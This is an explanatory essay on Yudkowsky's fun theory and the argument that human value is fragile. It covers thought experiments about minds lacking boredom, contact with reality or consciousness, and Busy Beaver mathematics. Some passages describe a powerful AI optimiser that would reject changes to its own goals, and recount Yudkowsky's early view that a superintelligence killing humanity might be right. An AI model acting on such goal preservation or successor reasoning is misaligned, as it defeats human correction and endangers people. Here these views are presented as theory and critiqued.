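# Boredom, novelty and fun theory in the argument that human value is fragile

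## The terms of the argument and how it arose

The fragility of value is the claim that a long-term future optimised for slightly wrong values may hold almost nothing of worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it forward on 29 January 2009 in a blog post, *Value is Fragile*. His best-known illustration is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might spend the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. The post came at the end of a series on what he called fun theory, his attempt to say what would make very long lives in a very capable civilisation worth living. Fun theory and the fragility claim both rest on a more modest claim, the complexity of value, that what humans want does not reduce to one or a few simple principles. Complexity alone does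 not imply fragility, since a future that lacked one of many human values could still hold much of worth.

### Means, ends and optimisers

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something the agent wants as a means to something else. Yudkowsky's example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) is a person whose sister has pneumonia. The person wants to give her penicillin only while they believe it will cure her, but they want her to live whether or not they believe that. English uses "want" for both, which is one reason people lose track of the difference when they argue about goals in the abstract.

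Sex with birth control is the standard example of a terminal value that evolved for instrumental reasons. Natural selection favoured ancestors who enjoyed sex, because the enjoyment led to children. Their descendants inherited the enjoyment without the reason for it, so they use contraception and still enjoy sex. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky gave the same explanation for human tastes for sugar, fat, novelty and challenge. He pointed out that a creature that cared only about leaving descendants could also eat and investigate things, but would do so only where it knew this would help it leave descendants.

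An optimiser is an agent that picks the action it expects to best achieve its goals. In the simplest version, it assigns each possible outcome a number, called a utility, and estimates how probable each outcome is after each action. For each action, it multiplies every outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the largest sum. Suppose the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0, and she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without. The expected utilities are then 0.9 and 0.3, so the optimiser gives the drug. The utilities represent only terminal values. Penicillin has no utility of its own; its value is instrumental, because it makes survival more likely, and it would lose that value if it no longer did. Yudkowsky offered this as a sketch, since the number of possible plans grows exponentially with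 their length and no real agent could check them all. The sketch does show that no step of the calculation tests whether the utilities themselves are any good.

The paperclip maximiser is the stock example of an optimiser whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. Paperclips stand for any simple goal that hardly anybody would want a universe devoted to. The maximiser need not be stupid or hostile, and it may learn physics, run factories and treat people well for as long as doing so produces more paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists it beside machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island or to calculate the digits of pi, and he thinks such goals would be easier to build into a machine than human ones.

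The last pair of terms, exploration and exploitation, comes from machine learning. Exploration means trying options of unknown worth, and exploitation means using the best one found so far. Suppose a man eats out every evening in a new town. His favourite restaurant scores 7 out of 10. An untried one has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 9 and will otherwise score 5, and a single visit will show which. On average, that visit will score 1.6 points less than his favourite would. But there is a one-in-ten chance that he gains 2 points on every later evening, an average gain of 0.2 points an evening. He should therefore try the new restaurant if he will have more than eight evenings left after the visit, and otherwise stay with his favourite. He gets nothing from variety itself and explores only to find somewhere better, so once no untried restaurant is likely enough to beat his favourite, he will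 eat there every night without regret.

### Machine heirs

In this debate, a successor is a non-human mind or civilisation that takes over the future from humanity. Some technologists in the 1980s and 1990s looked forward to successors. The best-known expression of this attitude is *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected people to take pride in being outgrown by them. J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, later described a similar prospect, in which artificial minds would grow better and wiser than their makers. The young Yudkowsky shared the hope. He had grown up on science fiction in which the villains enslaved aliens and thinking machines for being different and the heroes embraced them. From these books he took what he later called the cosmopolitan view,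 that minds very unlike ours, pursuing their own goals, would make a future just as worthwhile. In 2009 he wrote of the books, "I once believed them".

He also had a theory of why things would go well. In 1996 he came across the idea of the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than human ones begin to remake the world, and decided to devote his life to bringing it about. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as a refusal to admit what intelligence can do. He had needed intelligence to construct his own ethics, so he was sure that more intelligence would mean better ethics. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), his account of this period, sums up the conclusion as "supermorality".

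By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility cannot affect any choice and one may as well act as if life does have a meaning. Humans have failed to agree on what that meaning is, so they should build a superintelligence to find out. If a critic objected that the machine might kill everyone, the reply was that either killing everyone was right, or nothing was right and so building the machine was not wrong. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky traced the error to an assumption he had not thought to write down, that reasoning able to compel any mind would be the same thing as what people mean by "right".

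### *Singularity Fun Theory*

On 25 January 2002 Yudkowsky published *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) on his website. It addressed a problem that this faith in superintelligence had left open, namely whether people will be bored if they live for a million years with minds they can enlarge and rewrite. He opened by asking whether we will ever run out of fun, whether the best life is simply permanent stimulation of the pleasure centre, and whether people would have to remove their own dislike of repetition so that they could contentedly carve table legs for a thousand years.

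He divided the fear of boredom into separate fears. One was that a much smarter mind might generalise so well that all problems would look like the same problem. He replied that greater intelligence opens up more new problems than it uses up, though he admitted that he lacked the mathematics to prove it. Another was that a mind able to inspect its own workings might see only mechanical steps, each as dull as the last. He replied that such a mind could exempt those low-level steps from boredom, much as the human visual cortex does not tire of processing images. He recommended emotional involvement in an ever-growing space of new problems, with rewards along the way as well as at the end, and considered switching on the pleasure directly the least enlightened course.

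Yudkowsky found love a harder case. Much of human devotion developed amid danger, and in a safe world nobody would need to save a partner's life. He considered games in which people could still give each other help that mattered, and even a limited amount of "managed unhappiness" so that the help would relieve something real. He was not sure that adding unhappiness to a better world could be justified, and hoped for a more elegant answer.

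Two reservations on the page matter more for what followed than its solutions do. He called the whole discussion "rather shaky" because it presumed that some part of the human mental design would last indefinitely. The problem he was trying to solve therefore arose only for minds that could still be bored. He also conceded that, viewed abstractly enough, a drive to solve puzzles is as arbitrary as a drive to eat fat. He thought that if there were an objective morality, fun would probably turn out not to matter, and his paper would be "totally irrelevant". In early 2002 he still accepted that a superintelligence might discover something that mattered more than anything humans enjoy, and he did not treat that as a loss.

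### The change of mind

Yudkowsky described how he gave up this position in a series of autobiographical posts in September 2008. His first doubt came in 1997 or 1998. As he recalled in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), a dispute over molecular nanotechnology made him notice that the survival of intelligent life on Earth was at stake, but he concluded only that artificial intelligence had to come sooner. The doubt that undermined his position came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, might prefer a machine not to kill them even if life had no meaning. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) recounts how he tried to fix what looked like a minor flaw by working out a fallback morality that programmers could write into a machine in case it found none for itself. This made him think for the first time about a machine's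 values as something somebody has to specify.

He changed his mind slowly. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), in 2001 he still regarded "Friendly AI", the project of building machines whose goals are good for people, as a contingency plan, and in 2002 he was not yet sure that his original plan would have failed.

His thinking changed while he was trying to write a science fiction story whose plot turned on a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without thought or planning. He already had two other examples of things that bring about improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and the third showed him what they had in common. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) calls this an optimisation process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". On this description, a powerful mind has a model linking actions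 to outcomes and a utility for each outcome, and it steers towards the outcomes its utilities favour. It won't look for the meaning of life unless someone has given it that goal. He then went back to his 1997 design and asked what it would actually have done. He decided that, so far as the design was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

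*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) puts this realisation in late 2002, some months after the page on fun. Yudkowsky wrote these recollections six years later, and he said that he could not stand to reread his early work and was unsure of the order of events. But the January page, written at the time, fits them well, because its remark about objective morality is what one would expect if he had not yet given up the older hope.

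As long as he thought a superintelligence might discover what is truly worthwhile, it hardly mattered whether it cared about human enjoyment, because whatever it cared about instead would be better. Once he gave up that idea, it followed that a successor would care about fun only if something in its origins had made it care. The question then shifted from whether people would run out of fun to what the universe would lose if its inheritors had no interest in fun.

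### The posts on Overcoming Bias

He took up both questions on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, in a series of almost daily posts that began in mid-December 2008. LessWrong, the forum that grew out of the blog, reproduces part of his introduction to the series on its page *Fun Theory*. The introduction cites George Orwell's complaint that writers of utopias never describe a place where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky wrote the series partly because he thought people lose the motivation to work for a future they cannot picture wanting. He was also answering critics who argued that endless boredom was a reason to oppose longer lifespans and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. And he meant the series as a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. He thought that anyone who can say how a benevolent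 designer would arrange a world can see that this world had no such designer.

The main posts, with their dates in universal time, ran as follows.

| Date | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2008 | *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* | What people would do all day in a very good future |
| 19 December | *High Challenge* | Why a life without difficulty would disappoint |
| 20 December | *Complex Novelty* | What counts as a new experience, and how much novelty there is |
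| 2 January 2009 | *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* | Why the subject is worth the trouble |
| 6 January | *Emotional Involvement* | What would still matter to people in a safe world |
| 8 January | *Serious Stories* | Whether a good life needs pain |
| 11 January | *Continuous Improvement* | Whether life could keep getting better for a very long time |
| 18 January | *In Praise of Boredom* | Whether other minds would share the human dislike of repetition |
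| 19 January | *Sympathetic Minds* | The same question about fellow feeling |
| 25 January | *The Fun Theory Sequence* | A guide to the series |
| 26 January | *31 Laws of Fun* | The results as a list |
| 29 January | *Value is Fragile* | What happens to the future if human values are not passed on |

Most of the December posts return to the worries of 2002 and, like the old page, assume that future people will resemble us enough to be bored or delighted. The posts of 18 and 19 January drop this assumption and discuss minds with no human inheritance, and *Value is Fragile* draws the conclusion for the future as a whole. Yudkowsky said there that he was giving the conclusion without most of the reasoning, because a full defence would have meant going back through three quarters of what he had written for the blog.

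## The case that losing one value can empty the future

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. A goal system here is the part of a mind that ranks outcomes. A machine could inherit human values from its builders or by studying people.

Morals are what a person currently holds to be right, and metamorals are the standards by which that person judges and revises those views. Yudkowsky had explained the idea six months earlier in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), his account of what the word "should" refers to. He argued that when people call something right, they report the result of an enormous mental computation that nobody could write down. The computation covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether people control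 their own lives, and much else, including every argument that would change the person's mind if they heard it. A person's present values therefore approximate the ones they would hold after hearing all the arguments, so far as there is a coherent answer to what those would be. His usual example is slavery. People once thought it right to enslave defeated enemies, and their descendants came to see this as a mistake. A machine that copied only the morals of a given year would preserve that year's mistakes, because it would lack the metamorals needed to correct them.

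The thesis allows for a very strange future. Yudkowsky said he would be content with a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could not imagine and whose life stories he could not follow, and he expected such a future if it inherits human values. If it does not, he thought the result would very probably be something dull that nobody would mourn.

### Three minds with one value missing

The post supports this mainly with three thought experiments. In each, Yudkowsky removes one part of human value and asks what a powerful mind would do if it had only the rest.

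He begins with a mind that lacks boredom but keeps almost all the other morals and metamorals. It replays one excellent experience until the end of time, everywhere it can ever reach. In a later interview he described the machine taking stars apart for raw material and building whole civilisations of minds, all having the most exciting experience possible, again and again. He granted that the experience would be well worth having once.

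A made-up example illustrates how leaving out boredom alone could do so much damage. Suppose a mind has room for a thousand experiences and knows of a thousand different ones. The best scores 10 and each of the others scores 7. Having one of each gives 7,003 points and repeating the best one a thousand times gives 10,000, so a mind without boredom chooses the repetition. Now suppose a human judge thinks each repeat is worth half as much as the time before. For that judge, the repetitive future is worth less than 20 points however long it lasts, while the varied one is still worth 7,003. If the judge instead thinks every repeat is worth 5 points, the repetitive future is worth 5,005, about 71% of the varied one. The mind without boredom makes the same choice in both cases. Whether the result is nearly worthless or merely disappointing depends on how quickly an experience loses value when repeated,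 and Yudkowsky assumes that it loses almost all of it.

In the next thought experiment, the mind knows almost exactly which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own experience machine, after the device the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, which would give its users any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He says the future would have been good if the mind had pursued the feelings together with the things they are about.

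He calls this future boring and repetitive, although the mind itself feels that it is meeting one astonishing novelty after another. He objects that the novelty is false. This mind could have a fully human dislike of repetition and satisfy it with false novelty. The example is therefore relevant to boredom as well as to contact with reality, because a successor that inherited only the feeling of boredom could remove the feeling and keep repeating itself.

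In the last case, which is the converse, the mind has every human value except that it doesn't value conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them, and Yudkowsky thinks that a universe without a witness might as well not exist. He was less sure of this example than of the others, because he did not know whether such a mind is possible and admitted that consciousness still confused him. If anything clever enough to make discoveries had to be conscious and to value being conscious, this future could not happen. The claim that more than one omission is fatal would then rest on the other two examples, boredom and contact with reality.

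Yudkowsky wrote that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", and claimed only that more than one possible blow would do so on its own. His argument is therefore compatible with there being many human values whose loss would leave the future poorer but still worth having, though the post gives no example of one.

Yudkowsky had not settled on which values are critical. In *In Praise of Boredom*, published eleven days before *Value is Fragile*, he picked out sympathy, boredom and consciousness, while calling any such list a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated. The thought experiments in the later post leave out sympathy and add contact with reality. The claims also differ in strength. In the earlier post, losing one of the three values means losing "most of the expected value" of the future, whereas in *Value is Fragile* the future "becomes null". A future that kept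 a tenth of its possible worth would fit the first description but not the second. The weaker claim is easier to defend and would still be a strong reason for care.

In his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that the three thought experiments all describe rather specific ways of being slightly different from a human. Each removes one value entirely and leaves the others unchanged. Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's much broader claim that if one had an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the worth of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. The three cases give little support to that claim, because a mind with no boredom at all is a poor guide to a mind that gets bored a little less easily than people do.

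### Why a missing value stays missing

An optimiser would judge a proposal to change its goals by the goals it already has. If a mind without boredom considered giving itself boredom, it would predict that it would then spend less time on the best experience, and it would reject the change. This answers two objections that Yudkowsky expected, and that many people raise first. One is that no superintelligence would be so mistaken about what to do, and the other is that it would see that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. Yudkowsky also argues that a typical optimiser would explore only as far as exploring served its goals, and would never want novelty for its own sake. This is his answer to people who say that boredom must be universal because it evolved for a good reason.

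He calls the general principle "no free lunch". Valuable things come about because an agent that values them acts to create them. A wonderful alien civilisation will not appear from nowhere for humans, just as paperclips do not for a paperclip maximiser. If the values that favour such a civilisation are gone, no agent is left to work towards it or to want those values back, which is why he regards the loss as permanent.

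Natural selection is an obvious counterexample, because it had no goals yet produced creatures who love each other and write music. Hanson made a similar point in a comment on the post, asking whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that humans use the values evolution gave them when they judge its path to have been fortunate. This explains why the match between human values and human origins is no coincidence, but the principle as he stated it still fails, because valuable things did once appear with nothing aiming at them. The principle is more plausible for a universe that an optimiser already controls, since an undirected process would no longer have the space or the billions of years to produce such things again.

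Yudkowsky also responds to people who accept that successors would not share human values but expect them to have better ones. He points out that "better" presupposes a standard. An inventor may drop an old design rule to build a better mousetrap, but only for the sake of a higher rule about what mousetraps are for. Someone who gives up all the rules is just heaping up wood shavings. In ethics the higher rules are the metamorals, and he says they have to be physically stored somewhere and that the only place is human brains. Much of his answer to people who would welcome any successor depends on this claim.

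"Only" is probably too strong, and Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. In *In Praise of Boredom* he imagined an alien species that had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and thought humans might want to befriend it. Answering readers of *Value is Fragile*, he gave an evolved species a medium chance of having human-style boredom, and gave a low chance to a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving code or careless programming. The argument therefore applies more strongly to machines than to aliens.

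One reader seems to have suspected that a conclusion resting on so many posts was a long chain of reasoning, any step of which might fail. Yudkowsky said it was more like explaining to somebody why their lottery ticket won't win. The core argument is just that the space of possible goals is huge, the target is small and the aim is poor. The explanation is long because it has to answer each new reason for thinking the ticket will win. The size of the target depends on how much has to go right. If a good future required a hundred independent yes-or-no choices about a mind's goals to come out correctly, a random guess would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts. But no one proposes to choose a machine's goals by lottery, so the comparison works best against people who would leave the matter to chance.

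### The 2011 paper and the telephone number

Yudkowsky wrote up the argument for AI researchers in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011). A much shorter version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), appeared in the proceedings of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. He was answering two common reactions to the problem of making a superintelligence turn out well. Some researchers proposed one simple goal that they thought would be enough, and others objected that nobody should constrain an artificial mind at all. He concluded that the problem could be solved, but not simply, and recommended that machines learn human values in detail and then refine them by reflection.

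The paper gives two reasons why the problem looks easier than it is. People looking for ways to reach a goal consider only options that are already more or less acceptable to them, so they do not notice how much their other values have ruled out. They also tend to imagine a sensible ghost inside the machine, who will read the instructions and understand what the programmers meant. *Value is Complex and Fragile* (2012), a popular retelling, makes the same point with a man who asks his assistant in India to find him a bicycle he can buy that day. She sends a list of bicycles from all over the world. He asks for one in Oxford, and she sends expensive ones. He asks for a cheap one, and she sends children's bicycles. He asks for an adult's, and she finds some that need repair. He had wanted all these things from the start but had not thought to mention them. In the same way, programmers could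 leave boredom out of a mind without ever deciding to.

In the best-known passage, Yudkowsky considers what happens if the list of values is almost right. He calls this the one-wrong-number problem. His telephone number has ten digits, and dialling nine of them correctly may not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to him. Ninety other numbers differ from his in exactly one digit, and none is more useful for reaching him than a number chosen at random. In this analogy, being close to the target is worth nothing. Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* records that he also used the comparison in a separate argument about chimpanzees, which have many of the abilities behind human science but do essentially no science.

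The telephone number shows that some things work this way, but it isn't evidence that human values do. Opposite examples are easy to find, such as an address book, which is still useful with one entry missing. The paper cites the philosopher William Frankena's textbook *Ethics*, which has a well-known list of things worth having for their own sake, including "adventure and novelty". We can't tell from the form of such a list whether removing one entry would lose a small part of the total value or nearly all of it.

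*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) condenses the position of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, into a few paragraphs. It keeps the telephone number analogy but changes the thought experiment about boredom. It imagines an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a much lower "parameter setting" for boredom. The species might devote most of its computing power to replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. This version requires a stronger claim in one respect, because the damage now comes from a weakened value rather than a missing one. The pixel colours also improve on the original, because they show that a mind could obey a rule against exact repetition by changing one dot each time. A successor would therefore have to inherit a sense of what counts as new as well as the desire for it.

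MIRI concludes that designing a machine's goals is like having to reach a pass mark, rather than like a task in which each extra 10% of effort brings an extra 10% of reward. The telephone number comparison is stricter, because a caller needs all ten digits, whereas a pass mark can leave room for mistakes. MIRI does allow for some variation in the researchers' own values, provided the method for finding out what people value is right. It favours machines that work out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better over machines that follow a list of good ideas. If two projects both succeeded in building such a machine, and one had researchers who were 20% kinder, MIRI hoped that the two futures would be about equally good.

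### The argument as premises

Yudkowsky never set the argument out formally. A reasonable reconstruction is as follows.

1. Humans value many different things for their own sake. Among them are real novelty, contact with a world outside their own feelings, and conscious experience.
2. Human evolution produced this particular set of values, and intelligence does not require it. A mind can be extremely capable and have almost any goals.
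3. Without detailed and reliable inheritance from humans, a powerful mind will therefore very probably lack at least one of the values on which the worth of the future depends.
4. A mind that lacks such a value has no reason to acquire it, because it judges changes to its goals by the goals it has.
5. Powerful minds will determine what the future contains, and they will push it hard towards whatever scores best by their own goals.
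6. For some human values, a future that scores best by all the others, with that one left out, contains almost nothing of worth.
7. Therefore, unless the minds that shape the future inherit human values reliably and in detail, the future will very probably contain almost nothing of worth.

The argument covers two kinds of mind. The first, such as a paperclip maximiser, inherits no human values, and few people need a thought experiment about boredom to see why a universe of paperclips would be a loss. The second inherits nearly all human values. Somebody could accept that the first would produce a worthless future and still doubt that the second would. The thought experiments address this doubt, and they justify the words "detailed" and "reliable" in the thesis.

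The fourth premise is the most secure, at least for minds that fit the description of an optimiser. The second has wide support if read only as the claim that such minds are possible. The third is a stronger claim because it is about what minds will probably be like. For a mind that learns from people, whether it holds depends on how well the learning works.

The argument about boredom depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is that novelty is a terminal value. If people want new experiences only as a means to something else, such as knowledge or skill, then a capable mind that wanted the same results might seek novelty without inheriting boredom. Not everybody seems to value novelty for its own sake. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends endorse values that would allow the best experience to be repeated forever. He leaves open whether they would still do so on reflection, but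 if they would, it is unclear whose values the repeated future fails to satisfy. The second assumption is that the other values cannot make up for a missing one, however fully the future satisfies them. The third is that something will optimise the future strongly. A mind without boredom would fill the universe with one experience only if it had the power and the inclination to do so. A weaker mind, or one that shared the future with others, might repeat itself a great deal and still leave plenty of room for everything else.

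## What boredom is for, and whether novelty would run out

People mind some kinds of repetition and not others, so boredom can't be a plain dislike of repetition. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, though it means making the same motions for decades. But someone who had to play one level of Super Mario Brothers forever could fairly complain, even if the pixels changed colour slightly on each attempt. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* tries to explain the difference.

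### Where repetition is allowed

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that an activity is old, and therefore boring, if it teaches a person nothing new. He makes two exemptions. The first covers the lowest-level activities, such as breathing, cell division or, in a machine, the switching of transistors. There are so few ways of doing these things that nobody could avoid repeating them, and more interesting activities depend on them. The second covers the highest-level ones, such as reasoning from evidence or caring about minds rather than paperclips. These stay fixed, but they are part of who a person is, and they leave room for an immense variety of particular thoughts and lives. To show that abandoning them would not cure monotony, Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who gets sick of changing her beliefs in response to observation and decides to believe anything she reads on the message board 4chan.

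People should look for novelty in between, at the level of games, theories and works of art. On his account, something is novel if it has a learnable element that earlier insights don't cover. The static on an untuned television never shows the same picture twice, but it isn't novel, because after a few seconds there is nothing left to learn from it.

Yudkowsky's main example of the upper exemption is a conscious version of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. At first, it cannot see its own workings, and every game seems different as it meets new opponents and devises new strategies. Then it gains the ability to watch its program run, and finds the same routines scoring positions and sorting possible moves over and over. Yudkowsky admitted to a small, unreasonable fear that fully understanding intelligence would do this to him, because he would know that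 he could deal with every new problem in the same way, by being intelligent. He didn't expect this to happen, since he already knew roughly how learning works and had not tired of learning. A mind that could edit itself could also use the remedy from his 2002 page and exempt such processes from boredom. The later post adds a reason for doing so, which is that the variety in a chess player's life was always in the games, so there was no reason to look for it in the method of playing them.

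The account depends heavily on these levels, but Yudkowsky gives no rule for finding them. A golfer's fifty years on one course can be described as one activity or as a hundred thousand different shots. Robin Hanson made a related objection in the comments. He thought plenty of people were happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and wanted new cars and promotions mainly as signs of status, so he asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. Other readers replied that such lives vary more than they seem to from a distance. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of the point in the post. He expected people's actual boredom to respond to cruder things, such as predictability and effort, and he was describing how boredom ought to work in the long run. Describing an ideal protects the account from counterexamples, but also makes the account weaker evidence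 about what humans in general value.

Even if every capable mind had some such boredom, small differences in its definition could have large effects. A species satisfied by a new shade of pixel, like the one MIRI later described, could play its favourite game forever. A species with a much stricter standard than ours might look at one day in the life of one human and see no reason to look at another. Its civilisation would seem chaotic to humans, because its members would drop every game before they got good at it. Two species with similar standards might find each other worth visiting, since each would make art that the other had never seen but could recognise as skilful.

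Yudkowsky describes the restless civilisation as needlessly chaotic and lower in quality, which is far from worthless. If he is right, a successor that inherited too much boredom would do much less damage than one that inherited too little.

### Peer's table legs

If people should get bored with anything that no longer teaches them something, a long enough life might leave them bored with everything. Yudkowsky had discussed this worry four weeks earlier in *Complex Novelty*, which opens with a passage he found horrifying from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a human mind running as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. His exoself, a program that manages his mind, gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Just before he took up woodwork, he read all the higher mathematics in the central library and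 added several important results to group theory. Before that, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain.

Yudkowsky objects to Peer's lack of boredom. Peer has altered himself to find table legs fascinating, and might as well have altered himself to enjoy noughts and crosses. He learns nothing new from the latest leg, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time. Yudkowsky also took Egan to imply that after some group theory, some opera and the solution to consciousness, little was left to do. One reader disagreed, pointing out that the exoself picks Peer's occupations at random, so the table legs may have followed the harder pursuits by chance. On that reading, Peer's story is a warning about editing one's own interests and offers no evidence about whether interesting things run out.

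Yudkowsky's answer to that second question begins with a Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it can learn a lot from the first one. They learn that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest almost undisturbed, and they may discover parity, a property that no legal move can change and that makes some arrangements unreachable. (Yudkowsky struggled for months with a cube that was unsolvable because somebody had taken it apart and reassembled it wrongly.) A second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but it will be less unfamiliar. A larger cube, or a four-dimensional one, probably won't teach anything as basic. He concludes that learning is fun but uses up fun, and that a cleverer mind uses it up sooner because it learns faster. Taken to its conclusion, this would mean that Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge.

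A chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube. As a mind learns or grows, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others that used to be impossible become merely very hard. For example, it is easier to invent group theory after solving the Cube. Yudkowsky uses the term "Fun Space" for the problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for a mind and still have something to teach it. He thinks the human Fun Space is larger than the chimpanzee one by more than the difference in brain size would suggest.

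Yudkowsky then argues that Fun Space could grow very slowly and still be big enough. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits, so the number of problems a mind can represent doubles with every digit it can hold. Most of those problems are trivial, hopeless, or teach the same lessons as others. Suppose the number of enjoyable problems grows only as N squared. With N at 100, a mind could represent about 10^30 problems and enjoy 10,000 of them. With N at 200, it could represent about 10^60 and enjoy 40,000. The enjoyable share is much smaller, but there are four times as many enjoyable problems. He says that even this growth would provide far more fun than anyone could handle.

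The argument leaves out how quickly the mind gets through its problems. In the made-up example, the smaller mind finishes in 27 years if it solves one problem a day. The larger mind takes 55 years if it is twice as fast, but under 14 if it is eight times as fast. So growth in Fun Space helps only if it outpaces growth in speed, and Yudkowsky gives no estimate of either. He also assumes that some insights need a larger or better brain, though he notes that Egan seems to believe humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, a larger brain makes no new insights possible and mostly shortens the time it takes to get through those humans could already reach.

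His appeal to history is more persuasive. He asks how long someone would have to stay human to learn everything that people have ever learned from science, stories, games, plots and love affairs, counting each lesson once. Thousands of years of novelty then seem easy to believe in, but it is harder to be confident about billions.

A further worry was that there might be only so many insights as deep as parity. A mind that had learned them all would be left with shallower ones, until the most exciting thing it could learn was that 845 times 109 is 92,105. Yudkowsky replied that any list of the deep insights someone knows will be finite, and that this is no reason to think the list complete. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that more exist, so he turned to mathematics for one.

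### The Busy Beaver argument

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a small table of rules. Each row of the table is a state. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number for n states is the most steps an n-state machine can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No program can compute them all. Anyone who knew the number for n could tell whether an n-state machine ever stops by running it for that many steps, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle this question for every machine.

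Yudkowsky took this to suggest that larger machines keep doing new and interesting things that no summary of the smaller ones covers. A mind with infinite time could run every machine and would eventually see the champion of each size stop, though it would have no general way of knowing that it was the champion. There would then be something like an infinite series of deep insights, none of which reduces to the earlier ones. He called the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

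Part of the argument does follow strictly, since no finite set of sound methods can determine, for every machine, whether it halts. If one could, a program could try each method in turn and so compute the Busy Beaver numbers, which is impossible. But this doesn't guarantee that new methods will be deep or that anyone will enjoy learning them.

When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians believed that the fifth Busy Beaver number was 47,176,870 but had not proved it. Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth, predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would. An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved it in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that there are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but only 181,385,789 need attention once redundant ones are left out. The collaborators wrote programs that could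 each settle a large family of machines, and these handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it enters a loop. Another counts in a system based on the Fibonacci numbers. The computer proof for a third is almost 7,000 lines long.

These results fit both Yudkowsky's hope and the worry he was answering. Only about one machine in 14 million needed its own proof, so a modest number of lessons covered nearly everything, just as solving one Rubik's Cube leaves little to learn from a second. But the exceptions were surprises that nobody had designed. Hundreds of people joined the work, most without an academic post, which suggests that at least some people find this sort of novelty fun.

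The six-state case is much harder. In 2008 the best lower bound was about 2.5 × 10^2879. By 2022, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers had reached a bound with more digits than there are atoms in the cosmos. Blanchard and colleagues give a bound that is a tower of powers of two (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge's *BB(6)* page still listed 1,303 undecided machines, or 608 after grouping equivalent ones.

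One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, follows a simple rule about numbers. It starts at 8 and replaces each even number x with 3x/2 and each odd x with (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if the sequence has at some point included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. By a rough calculation, the chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famously hard problem about a similar rule.

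The later work improves Yudkowsky's argument in one respect. He needed infinite time because he imagined a mind that watched the machines run. The six-state champion runs too long for anyone to watch it stop. Researchers know that it does because they found rules that let them skip ahead, which took insight and a few years.

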